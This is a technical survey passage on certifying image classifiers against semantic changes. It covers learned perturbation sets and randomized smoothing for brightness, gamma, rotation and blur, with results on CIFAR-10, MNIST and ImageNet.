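Wong and Kolter's generator is the trained decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. The encoder takes both pictures of a pair and computes a range of suitable codes. The decoder rebuilds the altered picture from the original and a code. The prior predicts from the original alone which codes are likely. Training improves the rebuilt picture and pulls the encoder's codes towards the prior's prediction. After training, the prior sets the centre and scale of the latent ball for each picture.

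They propose two tests of the learned set. First, it should contain a close match for every real altered picture, which is checked by searching the latent ball for the code with the smallest error. Second, codes drawn at random from the ball should also produce good matches on average, which makes the set useful for generating training data. They prove that sufficiently successful training guarantees both. The proof for the first test mainly relies on averages. Suppose random codes give an average error of 0.004 and 80% of them fall in the ball. Then some code in the ball has an error of at most 0.004/0.8 = 0.005, because if every code in the ball had a larger error, those codes alone would push the average above 0.004.

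For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 kinds of severe blur, weather effects and digital damage. They then attacked several classifiers by searching the latent ball for the most harmful code. At the three radii they used, the ball contains 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes of real altered pictures.

| Training | Unaltered | Altered | Attack, radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
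| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Real altered pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random generated pictures | 94.5% | 90.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Attacks in the latent ball | 94.6% | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on generated pictures was better than training on the real altered ones in every column, so the generator had learned more than to copy its examples. It also helped with three kinds of damage that were absent from the training data, where accuracy rose from 85.0% to 89.9%. (The paper's text sets 66% at radius 3.9 against 17.8% for training on altered pictures, but 17.8% belongs to radius 10.2, and the matching figure is 37.2%.)

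A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each taken under 25 different lights, so the generator could learn shadows and reflections that no brightness formula contains. The network had to label the material of each part of a scene. At the largest radius, training against attacks in the latent ball raised accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 35.4%, compared with training on the photographs themselves. It lowered accuracy under ordinary changes of light from 45.2% to 41.7%. Wong and Kolter also certified their networks in both experiments by adding random noise to the latent code, so those certificates are statistical.

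Deterministic proofs exist for smaller problems. Ladner and colleagues report a competition benchmark in which a generator that slants MNIST digits feeds a digit classifier, and the latent ball surrounds the average slant. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. In another benchmark, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its distance from the centre line, its heading and two latent numbers for changes in the surroundings. A second network steers the aircraft from this image instead of classifying the image, and the verifier checks that the network's output stays close to a simple linear rule. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. A learned generator can therefore also represent camera motion, with four inputs and no assumption that the scene is flat.

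Mirman and colleagues' certificates for generated faces use the same idea, with a line between two latent codes as the range. According to Durand and colleagues, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) instead attach an encoder to the network and verify it directly in the latent space. This is very efficient, but the certificate applies to a modified network.

### Can a generator be trusted?

According to the 2024 paper on keypoint detection, the generator can bias the verification result, and users can't easily control how it changes the picture. If the generator misses some real changes, the certificate doesn't cover them. If it produces pictures that no real change would, verification may fail because of them, or succeed but prove the wrong label for some of them, as with large pixel balls.

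Wong and Kolter first test how closely the generator can match real pictures. On CIFAR-10, the average error of the best match is 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, as their definition suggests, a typical pixel is off by 0.07, or 18 steps on the 0–255 scale. A certificate for the learned set therefore doesn't strictly cover even the pictures that the generator was meant to imitate. In principle, adding a pixel ball around every generated picture could cover them. On that reading, though, the ball would need an ℓ2 radius of about 3.9, and the largest in the earlier comparison of certified CIFAR-10 networks was 0.42.

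The error can be far smaller if the generator is trained to reproduce a known formula. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes verifying an industrial wildfire detector. The sensor's manufacturer has an exact formula for how its optics blur a distant fire, but the formula contains operations that verifiers don't support. The engineers therefore trained a small network to reproduce it from the fire's horizontal and vertical offset, the width of the blur and the intensity. They report that the remaining error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Because they have the formula, they can measure the error at any setting, which nobody can do for weather. Measurements at sampled settings don't bound the error between those settings. Adding a proven limit on how fast the formula and the network change would bound it, by the same argument as for a grid of rotation angles.

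No comparable test exists for pictures that the set should not contain. Wong and Kolter's second test checks that typical codes give realistic pictures, but a verifier must also cover the least typical code in the ball. Wong and Kolter inspected samples and attacks by eye. For a safety case, people would have to label the most extreme pictures, as volunteers did for pixel balls in the study by Tramèr and colleagues.

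The complaint about control is also justified, because a latent radius of 10.2 has no unit. An engineer can specify 5 degrees of yaw but can't translate "moderate fog" into a radius without measuring where real foggy pictures lie in the latent space. Wong and Kolter make this measurement with percentiles, and even their largest ball leaves out a quarter of the codes.

A hand-written formula is easier to control but not necessarily more realistic. The brightness layer also leaves out shadows, and its users rarely measure the resulting error. Wong and Kolter's first test would work for formulas too. Given pairs of photographs of the same scene under different light, one can search for the brightness and contrast values that best turn one picture into the other and report the remaining error. None of the brightness or hue certificates described earlier includes this measurement.

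## Certificates that hold with high probability

All the verifiers described so far calculate bounds through every layer of a network, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an image, takes the most common prediction, and uses its frequency to calculate a certified range of alterations. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not the network itself, and has a small chance of being wrong.

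### Voting over noisy copies

In the standard version, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, each copy has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, gives most often. If that class has a vote share of at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

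R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Nobody can compute the exact vote share of a large network, so the program estimates it. It guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies, classifies another 100,000, and calculates a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies are assigned the guessed class, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits R to 3.8σ.

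More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary networks handle Gaussian noise badly, so the usual remedy is to train on noisy images. With this training, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The best deterministic result in the earlier comparison, from 2026, was 22.4% at radius 1. But a uniform brightness shift of 0.4 on an ImageNet image has an ℓ2 size of 155, far larger than any of these radii.

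### Moving the noise to the parameter

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the parameters instead. For brightness, every copy gets one random shift β, the same for all its pixels, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The certified range follows in four steps:

1. Let A be the set of total shifts at which the base classifier gives the original image the label c. The random shift β falls in A with probability p.
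2. Suppose someone has already brightened the image by γ. The smoothed classifier adds β to that, so the total shift is γ + β. The set A stays the same, but the bell curve is now centred on γ.
3. Only the probability of A is known, not its shape, so the proof assumes the worst shape. For positive γ, the ratio of the new density to the old one at a shift t is exp((γt − γ²/2)/σ²), which rises with t. The set that loses the most probability therefore consists of all shifts below a threshold, and the threshold must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) for the set to have probability p.
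4. After the move, this set has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − γ/σ). That is above one half exactly when γ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Negative shifts work the same way.

The smoothed classifier thus keeps its label for every |γ| < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose a network labels a picture correctly for brightness shifts from −0.3 to 0.5 and wrongly outside this range. With σ = 0.3, the vote share is Φ(1.67) − Φ(−1) = 0.79, and the certified range is ±0.25. The smoothed classifier withstands shifts from about −0.30 to 0.50, but you can't tell from the vote share alone that the upper limit is further away. Estimating the share from a sample of copies reduces the certified range to ±0.24 with 100,000 copies and ±0.20 with 1,000.

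Smoothing also deals with narrow failures between grid points. If the network also failed on an interval of shifts only 0.0001 wide, the vote share would fall by at most 0.00013. Smoothing doesn't detect such a failure, but the votes from other shifts outweigh it. For any network, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share provably changes by at most 1/σ per unit of the parameter, a kind of limit that was very hard to obtain for the network itself.

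### Changes that combine into one

Step 2 assumes that brightening by γ and then by β is the same as brightening once by γ + β. This matters because the deployed classifier receives only the altered picture and adds its noise to that. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) calls a change resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter value.

Brightness shifts without clipping are resolvable, and their parameters simply add up. Gaussian blur is similar, since blurs with squared radii of 4 and 5 combine into one with a squared radius of 9. Contrast and brightness together are also resolvable, but less simply. TSS defines the new pixel value as e^k(x + b). Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

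e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂),

so a change in contrast also rescales the brightness noise that follows it. TSS therefore first calculates how far the rescaling could lower the vote share, and then applies the Gaussian argument to both parameters together. Take a vote share of 0.95 and noise of 0.4 on each parameter. Without a contrast change, the certified brightness shift is 0.66. If someone raises the contrast by 20%, the guaranteed share drops to 0.94 and the certified shift to 0.50.

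Like some of the earlier brightness layers, these formulas leave out clipping, so the certificates don't strictly cover pictures saved as ordinary image files.

Gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power γ, needs no clipping, because the results stay between 0 and 1. The parameters multiply: (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). One can take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, and use Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) instead uses powers drawn from a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided distribution over positive numbers, with median 1. For a vote share of p, the certified powers then run from √(ln p / ln ½) to √(ln(1 − p) / ln ½), which is 0.39 to 1.82 when p is 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the Rayleigh distribution gave better certificates than Gaussian noise for small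 changes.

But storing the corrected picture with 256 levels per colour rounds its values, so two corrections no longer combine exactly into one. Muravev and Petiushko handled the rounding error by adding pixel noise as well, and certified accuracy dropped significantly.

### Rotation and the interpolation error

Rotation has a larger error of this kind because two 15-degree turns blur the picture more than one 30-degree turn. The set A in step 1 is then no longer right for step 2.

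Fischer and colleagues' remedy is to bound the ℓ2 distance between the picture rotated twice and the picture rotated once by the total angle. Call this bound E. They smooth the network with pixel noise until it withstands any change of ℓ2 size E, and then smooth the result again with random angles. They offer three kinds of guarantee:

- The heuristic version ignores the interpolation error and gives no certificate.
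- The distributional version estimates E from sample images, so that it holds for a stated share of pictures, or calculates it for each known test image.
- The individual version works on a received picture. It calculates bounds on every original that could have produced the picture and derives E from them.

A certificate for a received image may not cover the original, and the individual version solves this problem. Fischer and colleagues proved with 99% confidence that 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees had the same label as the unrotated digit. For larger images, the bounds on the original are a major difficulty.

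The two layers of voting require 2 million runs of the network for one MNIST digit, with 200 random angles and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The distributional version certified 85% of digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 25% of CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet it certified 6 to 12%, depending on whether E held for 99% or 75% of the images. The ImageNet figures apply only to random attacks, because calculating the worst interpolation error was too slow and Fischer and colleagues used the largest of ten random samples instead.

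TSS avoids rotating twice. It treats rotation as differentially resolvable, meaning that a resolvable change can turn one rotated version of the picture into any other. The simplest such change is adding the pixel difference between them. The procedure resembles a grid attack with a proof for the gaps:

1. Rotate the original to N evenly spaced angles.
2. Use pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 ball around each rotated picture.
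3. Calculate an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from any picture in the range to the nearest of the N pictures.
4. If every ball has the correct label and a radius above M, the balls cover the whole range and the certificate is complete.

For step 3, TSS samples more angles between each neighbouring pair and uses a proven limit on how fast the squared distance can change. This step doesn't involve the network, so TSS can add angles with little computation and reuse M for other classifiers. For CIFAR-10 rotations, it used 556 angles with 200 finer samples between neighbours, and computed M in under 2 seconds per image.

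A finer grid can bring M as close to zero as desired, but taking more samples doesn't remove the error from rotating twice. This is probably a major reason why TSS certifies more images. But TSS needs the unrotated original, so it can't certify an image when only the rotated version is available.

### Results on ImageNet

TSS gave the first ImageNet certificates for these changes that hold against any choice of parameters. The table shows results for 500 test images, with a failure probability of 0.1%. The first four rows used 100,000 copies per image, and rotation and scaling used up to 10,000 per grid point. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

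| Change | Range | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40%, ±0.4 | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

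The method is close to ideal for brightness changes. Nearly every image on which the attack failed had a certificate, and accuracy on unaltered images was 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network.

Results for rotation and scaling are much worse because their certificates rely on pixel noise. With noise of 0.5, the smoothed classifier labels only 46.2% of unaltered images correctly in the rotation test. Less noise (0.25) raises this to 55.6% but leaves only 9.8% certified, and more noise (1.0) lowers both figures. Under the scaling attack, the ordinary network is more accurate than the smoothed one, so smoothing provides a certificate but makes the network less robust in practice.

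*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to any combination of resolvable changes by numerically estimating how fast the vote share can change. On ImageNet it reports 69% for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, 68% for contrast changes of up to 40% and 66% for gamma values from 1 to 2. For translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction it reports 49%, against 28% for TSS. That gap is doubtful because those translations are at most 79 pixels long and TSS's own paper reports 50.0% for 100 pixels, so the comparison must have used different settings. The numerical estimate also introduces an error that the confidence level for the vote share doesn't include.

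### Changes without a convenient formula

Two zoom blurs in a row don't combine into a single zoom blur, and the same is true of pixelation. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) train a second network to imitate such changes. It encodes the image and the change's parameter separately, adds the two codes, and turns the sum into the altered image. The smoothed classifier adds noise to the parameter and to a hidden layer of this second network. The noise in the hidden layer compensates for the part of the change that doesn't combine in this way, and the certified range shrinks as that part grows.

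On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 44.6% of images for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. Earlier smoothing methods couldn't certify any of these changes. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6%, compared with 70.6% for TSS. The theorem allows for the second network's errors by reducing the certified range, but this requires a bound on the error. The learned perturbation sets described earlier have the same difficulty.

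Smoothing can also be applied to camera motion, by adding noise to the camera's position and angle. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lists two such methods by Hu and others, camera-motion smoothing and pixel-wise smoothing, as sources of certificates for visual perception. Sampling camera positions requires a picture from each one, which a single photograph can't provide when objects hide one another. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates new views of radar images and votes over them. It reports better accuracy under attack than with pixel noise.

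*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest method, which finds the 500 training images most similar to the input and adds more noise in the directions in which these images differ most. The certified set is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. On a smile detector, with σ = 0.5, the method certified 92% of 100 test images, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel noise.

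In these figures, an image counts as certified if the lower bound on its vote share exceeds one half, however small the resulting ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's size, like a latent radius, has no unit. The two methods also add different amounts of noise at the same σ, because the new one multiplies σ by the variation among similar images. The proof assumes that the noise set for the original image stays the same when the image is altered. A deployed system would instead set the noise using the altered image's nearest neighbours, and the certificate doesn't cover that case.

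### Statistical or deterministic?

A deterministic certificate applies to the original network, whereas a smoothing certificate applies only if the system uses the vote, because, as *Position* (2025) explains, the method certifies the smoothed classifier. Smoothing may or may not make the system more robust. Fischer and colleagues' heuristic version raised accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 images from 26% to 85%, though the angles seem to have been chosen by an attack on the original network. For gamma correction, Muravev and Petiushko found that a network trained on corrected images was almost equally robust with and without smoothing, so the main benefit of the vote was the proof.

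The failure probability is a smaller drawback than it sounds. At 0.1% per certificate, the expected number of invalid certificates among 10,000 is at most 10. With 100,000 copies, reducing the probability to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Deterministic proofs have no failure probability, although bugs in verifiers have produced false proofs. Durand and colleagues object that statistical verification is incomplete and that regulated industries such as aviation need formal guarantees. A regulator may well insist on a proof without a failure probability, but some deterministic methods, such as linear relaxation, are also incomplete.

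Prediction is faster with deterministic certificates. A network certified in advance runs once per image, while a smoothed network runs at least dozens of times. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's ImageNet experiments, a prediction using 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. Computing a certificate took 110 seconds. An attacker can also force a smoothed classifier to abstain near the edge of the certified range, where the vote may be almost tied.

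Smoothing's main advantage is that it scales to large networks. It works with any architecture and needs no access to the weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in 2019 that no other certified defence was feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. That is no longer true, but there are still no deterministic rotation certificates for a standard ImageNet classifier. Smoothing also works better when there are several parameters, because it doesn't have to divide their ranges into boxes. Li, Rimanic and colleagues used it to certify 32.8% of ImageNet images against blur, translation, brightness and contrast combined.

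The advantage mostly disappears on small images. TSS certified 97.4% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 50 degrees, usually in less than 100 seconds per digit. Super-DeepG certified a similar share for rotations of up to 30 degrees in less than half a second per digit. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, TSS certified only about 6 percentage points more images than Super-DeepG and 7 more than Certified Geometric Training, though each method was tested on a different network.
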